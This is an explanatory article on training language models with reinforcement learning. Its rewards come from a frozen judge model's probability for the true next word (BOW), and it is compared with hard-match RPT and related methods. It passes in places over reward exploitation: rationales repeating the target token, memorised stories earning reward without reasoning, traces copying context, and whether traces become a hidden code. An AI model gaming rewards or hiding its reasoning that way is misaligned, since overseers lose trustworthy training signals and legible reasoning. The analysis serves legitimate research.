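# Rewarding reasoning traces with a judge model's probability for the correct next word

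## What the judge reward is and what it replaces

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word of existing text. In 2025 several research groups tried a variation in which the model first writes out some reasoning about what the next word could be. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then makes useful reasoning more likely. This requires a score for each piece of reasoning. Under the simplest rule, the model names a word, and the reward is 1 if the word is right and 0 if it is wrong. The judge reward replaces this rule with a second language model, whose weights never change. This model reads the reasoning, and the reward is the probability it gives to the word that really came next. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Arizona State University proposed this scheme in *BOW* (short for "bottlenecked next word exploration") and reported gains over right-or-wrong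 training on general reasoning benchmarks.

The paper's example is the unfinished sentence "I like fruits a lot, so for lunch, I ate two". This text is the context, and the word that followed in the source, "pears", is the gold word. The model in training is called the policy, reinforcement learning's general term for whatever chooses the actions. It reads the context and writes a reasoning trace. Here the trace mentions the liking for fruit, the lunch and the number two, and concludes that the next word is probably a larger fruit such as apples, pears or bananas. The frozen second model, called the judge, reads only the trace and gives "apple", "pear" and "banana" a probability of 0.2 each, and "grape" 0.01. Since the gold word was "pears", the trace earns a reward of 0.2.

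### Next-token probabilities and the policy gradient

Language models work on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given some text, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here w is the token in question and v runs over the whole vocabulary. To write, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

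Ordinary pre-training adjusts the weights to increase the logarithm of P(gold token | context) at every position of a huge corpus. This works because the corpus contains the gold token at each position. But it doesn't contain the correct train of thought between "I ate two" and "pears", so the model has no reasoning text to copy. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such text, because the policy generates some traces, a reward scores them, and the update makes the better ones more probable.

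*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes the setup in the usual terms: the model is a random policy, each new token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. Policy-gradient methods then estimate how the expected reward J changes with the policy's weights θ. For a context C and a trace τ,

∇J(θ) = E[ A(τ) · ∇ log π_θ(τ | C) ]

The term π_θ(τ | C) is the probability that the policy writes exactly this trace, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A(τ) is the advantage, or how far the trace's reward lies above or below a baseline. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in the trace and a negative one lowers it. The reward enters the formula only as a multiplier, so it can come from a string comparison or another neural network without anyone having to differentiate through either. The drawback is that one number covers the whole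 trace, so a useful observation about lunch and a pointless aside in the same trace get the same credit.

The baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, computes it with an extra network that, as *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) points out, is usually about as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, drops that network. The policy writes several traces for the same context, and the group supplies its own baseline. BOW uses groups of five, for which the advantage of trace i is

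Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₅)) / std(r₁, …, r₅)

Suppose five traces about the fruit lunch receive rewards of 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0 (invented numbers). The mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is about 0.071, so the advantages are roughly 1.41, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41. The update makes the first two traces more likely and the last two less likely, and the middle one has no effect. If all five had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from this context.

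### The hard-match reward

The best-known version of the right-or-wrong rule is Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT). Dong, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research, Peking University and Tsinghua University published it in June 2025. The policy reasons at length and then puts its prediction in a box. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the start of the text's true continuation byte for byte and ends where one of the continuation's tokens ends, and 0 otherwise. If the text went on "pears and a plum", then "pears" would earn 1, and so would "pears and". A fragment such as "pea" would earn 0 unless a token happened to end there. The byte comparison lets the policy predict several tokens at once, or a string that is not a single token in its vocabulary.

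Dong and colleagues trained on OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. Many tokens in such text are easy to predict without reasoning, so they first used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to measure the entropy at each position and discarded the low-entropy positions. Entropy here is how widely the model's probability spreads over the 16 most likely tokens. They then trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason, with GRPO for 1,000 steps, each with 256 contexts and eight responses per context.

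They then measured how often the model got the next token right on 200 held-out samples, at positions above three entropy thresholds:

| Next-token accuracy (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, ordinary prediction | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

The gain over ordinary prediction is real but modest, a little over three points on the hard positions, and it requires a long chain of reasoning for a single token. The middle row is perhaps more informative. The untrained model lost nearly all its accuracy when asked to reason first, so training mostly recovered that loss. Some of the loss is probably due to format, because the prompt demanded the exact token, including any leading space. Across reworded prompts, the untrained model's accuracy ranged from 3% to 6%.

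*Reinforcement Mid-Training* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from another group, used RPT as a baseline for its own method and got similar results. RPT reached 23.03% on hard positions, against 19.64% for the starting model's ordinary prediction. But ordinary prediction by Qwen3-14B, a newer model of the same size without RPT training, reached 25.01%.

It is less clear whether RPT prepares a model well for further training. Dong and colleagues trained both models further with reinforcement learning on mathematics questions, after which the RPT model scored 58.3% and the starting model 52.7%. A model given continued next-token training on the same corpus ended far lower, at 13.0%. In the corresponding test by Tian and colleagues, the RPT model scored lower than the starting model, at 48.5% against 51.0%. The test sets had 200 and 600 questions, so chance could explain either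 gap between the RPT model and its starting model.

A good argument for the hard-match reward is that a string comparison leaves little to exploit. Dong and colleagues contrast it with Quiet-STaR, a 2024 method that rewarded a rationale for how much it helped predict the following text. They say this gave the model an incentive to repeat the target token in the rationale, which could harm the model. A reward based on another model's probabilities carries the same risk.

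### Why one observed word is a narrow target

Hard matching is a poor reward because most contexts allow more than one continuation. If the source text reads "I ate two pears", then "I ate two apples" would be just as good a sentence, and the text contains one rather than the other more or less by accident. A policy that reasons well about the context and boxes "apples" earns 0. A policy that reasons about something irrelevant and boxes "umbrellas" also earns 0, so the update does not favor the first over the second. A trace with no sensible reasoning earns 1 if it happens to end on "pears".

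*From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) objects to all methods that apply reinforcement learning to ordinary text, because a text can continue in many ways and the single recorded continuation is a poor substitute for a verified answer. It returns instead to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. This avoids the difficulty but gives up the advantage of using ordinary text, which is extremely plentiful and needs no labelling.

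In *RLP*, work from NVIDIA and several universities, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) keep the ordinary text but change the reward. They object that RPT's reward is sparse and binary and ignores the content of the reasoning. They instead use a graded reward, which is how much a trace raises the log-probability of the true next token compared with a prediction made without the trace. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base both ways. With equal compute, it averaged 42.86% on mathematics and science benchmarks under RLP and 35.68% under RPT. With equal amounts of input text, the averages were closer, at 43.35% and 41.69%, although RPT collected rewards at many more positions in that run. This is decent evidence that a graded reward can do better, but the two methods also differ in how they select training positions, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

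Dong and colleagues had tried some softer rewards and found that they performed about as well as the strict rule. One of them gave 1 for a correct token and, for an incorrect one, the model's own probability of producing that incorrect token. This replaces the zeros with a measure of how plausible the wrong guess was, which does not depend on the gold word. The result is therefore little evidence about a reward that measures how well the reasoning supports the gold word.

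Shen and colleagues make a related criticism of next-word training in general. A model trained only on the gold word can learn shallow associations, such as the one between "Bruce Lee" and "Kung Fu", and can learn what follows without learning why. They want traces that work through the clues in the context and describe the range of words that would fit. A rule that checks one boxed word gives no credit for such a description, so they use a judge to score the traces.

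### The BOW loop

Training with the judge reward repeats five steps.

1. Cut a text just before some word. What precedes the cut is the context, and the word itself is the gold word, which the policy never receives.
2. Give the context to the policy, which writes five traces. The prompt asks for a description of the plausible next words, and for text that makes sense to a reader without the context.
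3. Give each trace on its own to the judge, which returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
4. Look up the gold token, meaning the first token of the gold word. Its probability is the reward: r = P_judge(gold token | trace).
5. Turn the five rewards into group-relative advantages and update the policy's weights. The judge stays as it was.

In practice BOW flattens the judge's distribution with a temperature and sets rewards outside its top tokens to zero before step 5.

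The gold word thus affects the policy only through a single number per trace. Unlike ordinary pre-training, the training objective has no term that directly raises the policy's own probability of writing "pears". The policy also doesn't have to commit to a word. The trace that describes larger fruits gets a reward of 0.2 when the gold word is "pears", and would get the same if it were "apples" or "bananas". The author's arbitrary choice of fruit therefore no longer determines whether a trace gets full reward or none, but a trace about umbrellas would still get almost none.

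A trace that predicted only "pears" would presumably earn more than 0.2 here, so the reward alone does not rule out narrow guessing. Shen and colleagues therefore test two variants. BOW-Core uses only the judge reward, and BOW-Reg adds a penalty for traces that narrow the candidates too far. They use these names in the latest version of the paper, where they also call the judge a "frozen scorer". In earlier versions, they called BOW-Core "BOW w/o reg." and BOW-Reg just "BOW".

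The hard-match baseline in their experiments also changed its name, from "No-Judge" to "BR", for binary reward. Its prompt is nearly the same as BOW's, except that the policy must end by boxing the word it predicts as most likely. The reward is 1 if the first token of that word equals the gold token and 0 otherwise, which is a simpler test than RPT's byte comparison.

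## Preparing the training words, the prompts and the judge model

### Selecting the positions

The BOW loop starts by cutting a text just before a chosen word, and most words are poor choices. For example, after "During her last visit, my mom gave me a pair", the next word is almost certainly "of". Every trace would point to "of", so the five rewards would differ by little more than noise.

Shen and colleagues use this sentence in their data filter's prompt to show a word that should be left out. To show a word that should be kept, they use a longer version of the story. The mother gives the narrator a pair of socks and a swimsuit, and much later in the text the narrator says "This winter, to stay warm, I put on a pair of". Jeans, socks or gloves would all fit, but a reader who remembers the gift will favor socks and see that the swimsuit is no help in winter. The word therefore depends on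 common sense and on a fact from much earlier.

The filter is GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. It receives the context and the text that followed, and returns true or false for whether the next word takes non-trivial reasoning to derive, plus an explanation. Having the actual next word in its input helps it reject words that are hard to predict only because the writer chose them arbitrarily, such as a new character's surname. But a word can also look derivable once it is known, so some arbitrary words probably get through.

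The training texts are mystery stories, in which a late word often depends on an early clue. *True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022) collected 191 of them from the website 5 Minute Mystery as a test of reasoning. The stories average 1,204 words, and each ends with a multiple-choice question, usually about who is guilty. Human solvers answer correctly 47% of the time. Shen and colleagues took 178 stories and obtained about 45,000 pairs of a context and a gold word. Assuming average length, the filter kept about 250 words per story, or roughly one in five. The contexts from one story overlap heavily, so the data are less varied than the figure of 45,000 suggests.

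*Watson & Holmes* (2026) points out that the puzzles come from an online platform, so language models may have been trained on some of them. A policy that has memorized a story could name the gold word without any reasoning, and it would still earn a high reward.

To test the filter, Shen and colleagues also trained on the same number of randomly chosen words. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, the average score on general reasoning benchmarks fell by 0.26 points, from 70.84 to 70.58, which could easily be chance. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it fell by 1.08 points, from 67.41 to 66.33. On a test of choosing the right next word from a few candidates, Qwen lost 0.20 points and Llama's score did not change. Shen and colleagues conclude that the filter is not the main source of BOW's gains, which seems right. The random words presumably came from the same stories, though, so the test provides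 little evidence about whether mysteries were a good choice of text.

The entropy filter that Dong and colleagues used for Reinforcement Pre-Training is cheaper. At each position it computes

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

over the top 16 tokens of a small model. If one token has nearly all the probability, H is close to 0. Three equally likely candidates, say jeans, socks and gloves, give 1.10 with natural logarithms. A single pass of the small model over a text yields the entropy at every position, while BOW's filter has to consider each word separately. The weakness of entropy is that it measures uncertainty of any kind. The new character's surname would pass this filter easily, although no amount of reasoning could recover it. The filter would also drop a position where the small model is confident and wrong, which may be just where reasoning would help.

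Other groups have kept the entropy idea but changed how they apply it:

- *LoopRPT* (2026), which trains models that run the same layers several times over, measures entropy during training with a teacher copy of the model. It trains only on the most uncertain fraction of positions in each text.
- *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) divides a text into chunks and draws one position from each, with higher odds for higher entropy. This spreads the hard positions over the whole text.
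- Tian and colleagues apply reinforcement learning to selected tokens and ordinary next-token training to the rest, so that the easy words still contribute something.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues pick one random token per document because they object to making training depend on a separate small model. Their graded reward can increase with a small improvement at any position, which a hard-match reward cannot. BOW's test with random words fits this view, since a graded reward seems to work almost as well with random positions as with carefully chosen ones.

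### Writing the prompts

BOW's policy prompt describes next-word prediction as a search for a "comprehensive but small enough set of possible next words", followed by an estimate of each word's probability. The prompt then requires the policy to describe this set in concise and unbiased language, without missing any possibilities or trying to list every word.

Three examples show how specific the description should be. If the context is only "I", the best possible answer is that the next word is probably a verb for something humans do. For the fruit lunch, the policy should reason its way to nouns for larger fruits. For "1+1=", so few words could follow that the policy should list them. The prompt ends with an instruction to make the output self-contained, since the judge will receive only the trace.

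In the latest version of the paper, Shen and colleagues sum up the desired trace as self-contained, neutral and comprehensive. A neutral trace does not argue for a favorite before considering the alternatives.

The prompt for the hard-match baseline differs from BOW's mainly in telling the policy to box one word and in leaving out the "I" and "1+1=" examples. It keeps the request for self-contained output, which has little purpose when no second model reads the trace. A hard-match reward requires the boxed word, but the examples could have been kept. Without them, the two training runs differ in slightly more than the reward, and the hard-match policy gets less guidance on how broad its description should be. This is probably a minor flaw.

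Prompt wording can matter a good deal at the start of hard-match training. Dong and colleagues tried seven prompts on their untrained model, with eight responses per context. At least one of the eight was correct for 8.5% of contexts with the prompt they later used in training, and for 19.0% with the best prompt. The policy learns nothing from a context where all eight fail, so the best prompt would have more than doubled the share of useful contexts in the first steps. That prompt asked the model to list several possible tokens before choosing one, but this may not be why it did well, because another prompt with the same request reached only 11.0%.

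The judge prompt is much shorter. It begins with instructions to predict the next word of some context from a thought about that word, followed by the trace and then "Next Word:". The reward depends only on the judge's probabilities for the token right after that colon.

### Fixing the target token

The judge outputs probabilities for tokens, but a gold word may consist of several. The probability of all its tokens x₁, x₂, … in order is a product:

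P(x₁, x₂, … | trace) = P(x₁ | trace) · P(x₂ | trace, x₁) · …

BOW uses only the first factor, the probability of the word's first token under the judge's tokenizer, which may split the word differently from the policy's. This takes just one judge pass over each trace, whatever the gold word is, and doesn't lower the reward for a word merely because it has more tokens.

There is some evidence that ignoring the later tokens does little harm. Dong and colleagues tried a hard-match reward that checked only the first token of the prediction, and it performed about as well as their byte comparison. They did not test a reward based on the first token's probability.

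The drawback is that different words can share a first token. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, give the example of "matron", which the older model GPT-2 splits into "mat" and "ron". "Mat" and "matron" would then have the same gold token, so if the correct word were "matron", a trace that pointed to "mat" could earn a high reward. Sometimes the sharing is harmless or even useful. In the fruit example, the judge's probability of 0.2 for "pear" counts toward the gold word "pears", and few people would want to punish a trace for the missing "s". The worst cases are probably rare names, whose first token may be just one or two letters that begin many other words.

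Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens would not fully solve this. When "mat" is the gold word, its single token still collects the probability of "matron", because nothing in the calculation requires the word to end there. Oh and Schuler prove that word probabilities computed in this way can add up to more than 1. Their correction includes the probability that a new word starts next:

P(mat) = P("mat" token | text) · P(new word | text, "mat" token) / P(new word | text)

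A judge that answers with one word would need a similar factor for the probability that the answer ends after "mat". For a one-token word, computing this factor requires a second pass, which may not be worth the extra compute when most gold words are unambiguous.

Leading spaces are a more practical danger. Most tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word, so the same word has one token with a space and another without. *Mind the Gap* (2025) shows that in Llama 3.1 the letter "D" is token 35 without the space and token 423 with it. BOW's judge prompt ends in a colon, so if the judge continues the text, the natural next token is " water", with the space. If the prompt already ends in a space, or if the answer opens a new turn in a chat, the natural token is "water". A program that looks up the wrong token will read a probability near zero for every trace, good or bad, and will not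 report an error. Printing the judge's most likely tokens for a few traces before training will show which form appears.

Even when the prompt and the token fit together, the two conventions give different results. *Mind the Gap* compared them on multiple-choice questions with 15 models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also BOW's judge, scored 68.73% on the knowledge test MMLU when the space belonged to the answer token and 67.28% when it belonged to the prompt. The largest difference was over 11%, for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on another test.

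Attaching the space to the answer also tended to improve calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration matters more than accuracy here because the reward is itself a probability. In the test most like a judge reading a trace, Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before it answered. Attaching the space changed accuracy by less than half a point, but the calibration error was 3.75 with the space and 6.36 without it. It therefore seems best to end the judge prompt at the colon and look up the token that includes the space, provided that the judge continues the text directly.

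Capital letters cause a similar problem. "Water" and "water" are separate tokens, and the judge might well capitalize a one-word answer after "Next Word:". One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the variants, with and without the space and the capital. This would occasionally merge two different words, such as "polish" and "Polish", but missing half the judge's probability because of a capital letter is a bigger problem.

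### Choosing the judge

Shen and colleagues use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the judge for both of their policies. One of the policies starts out as the same model, and the other is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They justify the choice with an example about a marathon runner who feels dizzy from dehydration and grabs "a bottle of" something at an aid station. The trace names water, sports drinks, juice and electrolyte solution as possibilities. They gave it to both models and looked at the 20 most likely next tokens:

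| Next token | Llama-3.1-8B: probability (rank) | Qwen2.5-7B: probability (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| water | 0.7575 (1) | 0.9995 (1) |
| sports | 0.0228 (5) | 0.0004 (2) |
| electro | 0.0074 (7) | not in top 20 |
| juice | 0.0024 (10) | 0.0000 (13) |
| drink | 0.0011 (11) | not in top 20 |
| energy | 0.0007 (16) | not in top 20 |

Shen and colleagues infer that Qwen relies on its prior knowledge and ignores most of what the trace proposes. Llama spreads its probability more widely, but it doesn't weigh the trace's suggestions evenly either. It gives "water" about 33 times the probability of "sports", although the trace lists the two one after the other. Three tokens that are not in the table rank between them. Some of these may be "water" again with a capital or a space, in which case Llama's probability is more concentrated than it appears.

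A single trace is weak evidence, and the table shows only how that trace divides the probability among several words. Training compares several traces for the same gold word. If that word is "juice", the judge has to give a higher probability to a trace that mentions juice than to one that doesn't. Qwen might do this reliably even if both probabilities are tiny, and the group-relative advantage removes their overall scale by dividing by the standard deviation. The flattening temperature, which BOW sets to 5, also shrinks Qwen's ratio of roughly 2,500 to 1 between "water" and "sports" to about 5 to 1.

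When Shen and colleagues trained with other judges, the results did not support their reason for preferring Llama, which was Qwen's overconfidence. A Qwen judge raised the average score by 0.87 points, and a Llama judge with only 1 billion parameters raised it by 0.27. If overconfidence were a serious problem for training, the Qwen judge should have lowered the score. The differences are no larger than those in the test of the data filter, so they are also weak evidence that Qwen is the better judge. It seems more likely that the choice of judge matters little for these benchmarks, at least among models that can follow a simple description.

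A small judge is then the sensible default. It mainly saves memory, because the judge has to stay loaded alongside the policy throughout training. It saves less computation, because the judge processes the finished trace in a single pass, while the policy needs a separate pass for every token it generates.

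## Why the judge reads only the trace

Shen and colleagues give the judge the trace but none of the text that the trace is about, because a judge that also had this context would predict the next word well after almost any trace. Given the sentence about the dizzy marathon runner who grabs "a bottle of" something, a judge would probably rank "water" first whether the trace discussed dehydration or something unrelated, so the two traces would earn similar rewards. When the judge sees only the trace, a clue in the context can raise the reward only if the policy writes it into the trace.

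Three theorems support this choice, and they share one setup. C is the context, τ the trace and Y the gold token. The policy writes τ from C and never receives Y, so τ adds no information about Y beyond what C provides. The conditional mutual information I(Y; τ | C), which measures how much τ reduces uncertainty about Y once C is known, is therefore zero.

### What a trace-only reward encourages

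The theorem about trace-only scoring concerns sufficiency. A trace is sufficient if it supports the same prediction as the context it came from, so that P(Y | τ) = P(Y | C). Shen and colleagues assume a calibrated judge, whose probability for Y matches the true P(Y | τ). They also assume that the reward is the logarithm of this probability. The average reward is then

E[log P(Y | τ)] = −H(Y | τ)

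where H(Y | τ) is the average uncertainty about the gold token that remains after reading the trace. The predictive information that the trace fails to pass on is

I(Y; C | τ) = H(Y | τ) − H(Y | C)

This holds because τ adds no information about Y beyond what C provides, so H(Y | C, τ) equals H(Y | C). H(Y | C) depends only on the text, so the policy cannot change it. Anything that raises the average reward must therefore shrink the loss, which is zero exactly when the trace is sufficient.

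Suppose that in the story about warm clothes, the mother gives socks half of the time and gloves the other half. The narrator puts on her gift 80% of the time and the other item 20% of the time. If every trace says only that the next word is something warm, a calibrated judge gives each word a probability of 0.5, and the remaining uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.69. If the trace mentions the gift, the judge can give 0.8 to the gift and 0.2 to the other item, which cuts the uncertainty to 0.50. The vague trace loses 0.19, so the policy earns more by mentioning the gift.

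BOW trains with the probability itself rather than its logarithm, so the theorem applies to a slightly different method. In the example, the same trace still gets the higher average reward, because mentioning the gift raises the average probability of the gold word from 0.50 to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. More generally, if the judge is calibrated, the average reward for a trace is Σ P(y | τ)², and the average of this over all contexts is highest when the traces are sufficient.

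Calibration is the harder assumption to accept. BOW deliberately flattens the judge's prediction before computing the reward. The prediction may also follow whatever the trace asserts. If a trace led the judge to predict with certainty that the narrator would wear the gift, the plain reward would average 0.80, compared with 0.68 for a calibrated prediction. A logarithmic reward would penalize that trace severely.

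A bigger limitation is that the theorem favors traces that carry information, whether or not they contain reasoning. A trace that only copied the context would be perfectly sufficient. Shen and colleagues accept that a trace may restate parts of the context, and their sample traces do so freely. For the sentence "The thunderstorm was getting closer, so I rolled up the", the traces from both BOW variants begin by quoting the sentence in full. The judge then sees the whole context, and the rest of the trace may contribute little.

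This is probably less of a problem in training than in these short samples, because most training contexts are much longer and the policy would need a very long trace to copy one. Picking out the mother's gift from several hundred words is a useful part of reasoning. But the policy can still easily quote the last sentence before the gap, which often contains most of what a reader needs to guess the next word.

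BOW-Reg encourages sufficiency more directly. It penalizes the distance between the judge's prediction from the trace and its prediction from the context. The penalty is zero when the two predictions agree, which is the theorem's condition with the judge's predicted probabilities in place of the true ones. The judge therefore reads the context in a separate pass, but the context cannot raise the reward of a trace that omits it.

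### When the judge also sees the context

For joint scoring, in which the judge receives both C and τ, Shen and colleagues assume that the judge is Bayes-optimal. This means that it makes the best possible prediction from everything in its input. Since τ adds nothing to C, the prediction is the same with and without the trace:

P(Y | C, τ) = P(Y | C)

Every trace for the same context then earns log P(Y | C). The expected policy gradient is this constant times E[∇ log π(τ | C)], which is always zero:

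E[∇ log π] = Σ π · (∇π / π) = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0

With BOW's groups of five the result is visible without any calculus, because five equal rewards give five advantages of zero.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on assuming a Bayes-optimal judge. Such a judge already draws every conclusion that the context supports, so reasoning can't improve its predictions. Trace-only scoring would be nearly pointless with this judge too, because a trace that copied the context would earn the highest possible average log reward. Reasoning helps real judges only because their computation is limited.

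*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this idea precise. In the ordinary mathematical sense, an encrypted message contains all the information in the original, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but the message is useless to a reader without that computation. The paper therefore defines information relative to a restricted family of predictors. Processing a message can then create usable information, which is impossible under the ordinary definition. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives the more everyday example of a model that learns more easily from embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, than from raw sequences of words, although the embeddings contain nothing new.

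A trace can also raise the probability of the correct next word when the judge has the context. A mystery story may contain enough clues to identify the thief, but an 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to work this out in the single pass that produces the next token. If the trace sets out the deduction, the probability of the thief's name should rise, even if the judge has read the whole story.

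Joint scoring seems to work in practice. The method by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, which beat Reinforcement Pre-Training, keeps the context visible when it scores a trace. Shen and colleagues ran a simplified version of that method on their own data. With Qwen, it averaged 69.62 over their ten reasoning benchmarks, against 69.72 for BOW-Core and 69.66 for the untrained model. With Llama, it averaged 66.91, against 68.23 for BOW-Core and 67.11 for the untrained model. These results slightly favor trace-only scoring, mainly on Llama. But the joint version also used a logarithmic reward and a copy of the starting policy as its judge, so the visible context may not be the reason for the difference.

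The more realistic worry about joint scoring is a weak signal. If the judge relies mostly on the context, the rewards for five traces might differ only in the third decimal place. The group-relative advantage would scale these differences up to the usual size, so the update would be as large as ever but based on incidental wording that affected the judge's probabilities.

Shen and colleagues also object to joint scoring because of bias. Given a text that begins "Mary works in a hospital", describes her day at greater length and ends with "Mary is a", Qwen favors "nurse" over "doctor", although both fit. They argue that a reward based on the full context can turn this mild preference into a confident argument for "nurse". That may be true, but hiding the context does not obviously help. If the gold word is "nurse", a trace that argues only for "nurse" will still get a higher reward than one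 that lists several jobs. A judge that saw the context could at least use it, and not just the trace, to give "doctor" some probability.

There are also designs that keep the input visible on purpose, in order to measure what the reasoning adds to it. *REV* (2022), a method for evaluating written explanations, compares an explanation with a "vacuous" one that merely combines the question and the answer. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) treats the question as given and aims for traces that add information about the answer. It also attaches a cost to every token of the trace:

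cost(τ) = Σ −log Q(τ_t | τ_<t)

Q is the probability that a frozen base model assigns to the text, so the objective penalizes surprising text more. Under this objective, copying the question adds a penalty and has no benefit. BOW's policy, however, has to restate part of the context because its judge reads only the trace.

Showing the judge the input does not prevent every shortcut. *RORA* (2024) points out that an explanation can score very well on how much it adds to the question by restating the answer. This is less of a concern for next-word training, whether or not the judge sees the context, because the policy isn't given the gold word and can include it in a trace only by predicting it.

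### A direct comparison on questions and answers

The best comparison of the two designs comes from question answering. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, train a model to answer from its reasoning alone. "Markovian" means that the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the trace. In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B reads a question and writes a trace of at most 50 to 150 tokens, depending on the task. The same model then predicts the answer without the question. The reward is

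R = ln π_θ(answer | trace) − ln π′(answer | trace′)

Here π_θ is the model in training, π′ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and trace′ is the frozen copy's trace for the same question. Unlike BOW's judge, the reader changes during training, because the same weights write and read the trace. An extra term in the gradient also directly trains the model to predict the answer from the trace.

For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained another version that could still see the question when it answered:

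| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Trace only | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |

In the addition task, showing the judge the question does not remove the learning signal. An 8-billion-parameter model can hardly add fifteen numbers in one pass, so the judge still needs the running totals in the trace. Joint scoring therefore rewards good traces, and accuracy reaches 97%.

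Hiding the question barely changes scores on three of the tasks, but lowers them by about six points on GSM8K and thirteen on MMLU. Each GSM8K and MMLU figure has a margin of error below three points, so these two drops are probably real. An MMLU question comes with four answer options, and fitting everything relevant into 150 tokens may be difficult. The drop on GSM8K may have more to do with the training recipe, since trace-only training reached 62.2% without the extra gradient term for reading the trace, close to the version with the question. This variant is also more like BOW, which never trains its judge.

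Part of the gain over the starting model comes from learning to be brief, so the gain is less dramatic than it looks. On GSM8K the limit is 100 tokens. In one published example, the starting model reaches that limit while still setting up an equation, whereas the trained model solves the same problem within it.

Viteri and colleagues also tried a task closer to next-word prediction. The model read 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, wrote at most 50 tokens and then predicted the next 100. The normalized log-probability of the true continuation rose from −3.20 to −2.56 when the model predicted from the trace alone, but only to −2.90 when it could also see the article. The original text should help prediction, so the smaller gain suggests that the version with the article trained less well. In a sample trace about cell death, the trained model mostly repeats the start of the article under the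 label "Compressed text". The prompt had asked for compression, but a reward for traces that suffice on their own would also be expected to produce this repetition.

To measure how much the models depended on their traces, Viteri and colleagues damaged the traces by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting off the beginning or end. On Wikipedia, the log-probability fell further in the trace-only model than in the model with the article. The difference was 0.24 when they damaged 20% of the trace and 0.98 when they damaged all of it. On the question tasks, damage lowered the trace-only model's accuracy by an average of 8.9 points more than the other model's. The gap was 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 5.3 on GSM8K.

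Much of this difference follows from the setup, because a model that can see the question can use it when the trace is damaged. Addition is again the exception. Replacing 20% of the characters destroyed roughly half of the correct answers in both versions, and the trace-only model lost 1.5 points less when averaged over all types of damage. When there is no shortcut from question to answer, the model relies on its trace whether or not it can see the question.

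As training went on, Llama's traces also made the correct GSM8K answers more probable for Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and even GPT-2. Viteri and colleagues take this as evidence that the traces are in ordinary language rather than a hidden code, which GPT-2 would be too weak to decipher. The result is reassuring for BOW, whose judge is often a different model from its policy. But the sample traces end by stating the answer, so GPT-2 may only need to read the last line, and the test is weak evidence that other models can follow the steps.

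### When the reward checks only the answer

The remaining theorem is about hard-match training, where the policy writes a trace and then an answer ŷ. The reward g(ŷ, Y) depends on the answer and the gold token, but not directly on the trace. Shen and colleagues split the policy gradient into two parts:

∇J = E[g(ŷ, Y) ∇ log π(ŷ | C, τ)] + E[Q(C, τ) ∇ log π(τ | C)]

The part of the gradient with g trains the answer, and the part with Q trains the trace. Q(C, τ) is the average reward the policy earns when it answers after writing τ. If the policy gives the same answers regardless of the trace, Q is the same for every trace, and its part of the gradient vanishes for the reason given above for joint scoring. The part with g can then keep improving the answers while nothing trains the trace.

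The theorem shows only that this can happen. Next-word prediction looks vulnerable because language models already learn to predict the next word in one pass. Dong and colleagues found a small gain over ordinary prediction, which suggests that most of the correct answers may have needed no trace.

Models seem to rely more on their traces when the task is harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct chains of reasoning from Gemma-2-9B-IT, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. The errors were numerical on GSM8K and verbal on the other two, so the GSM8K figure is not fully comparable. But the same kinds of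 verbal error led to wrong answers 12 to 24 percentage points more often on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU. BOW's data filter keeps words that need reasoning, so it should also make the model in the hard-match baseline less likely to produce a trace it doesn't rely on.

These models were not undergoing hard-match training, though. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied what such training does to the traces. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle from the ReasoningGym collection, with 20,000 examples of each. The reward came entirely from a rule-based check of the final answer.

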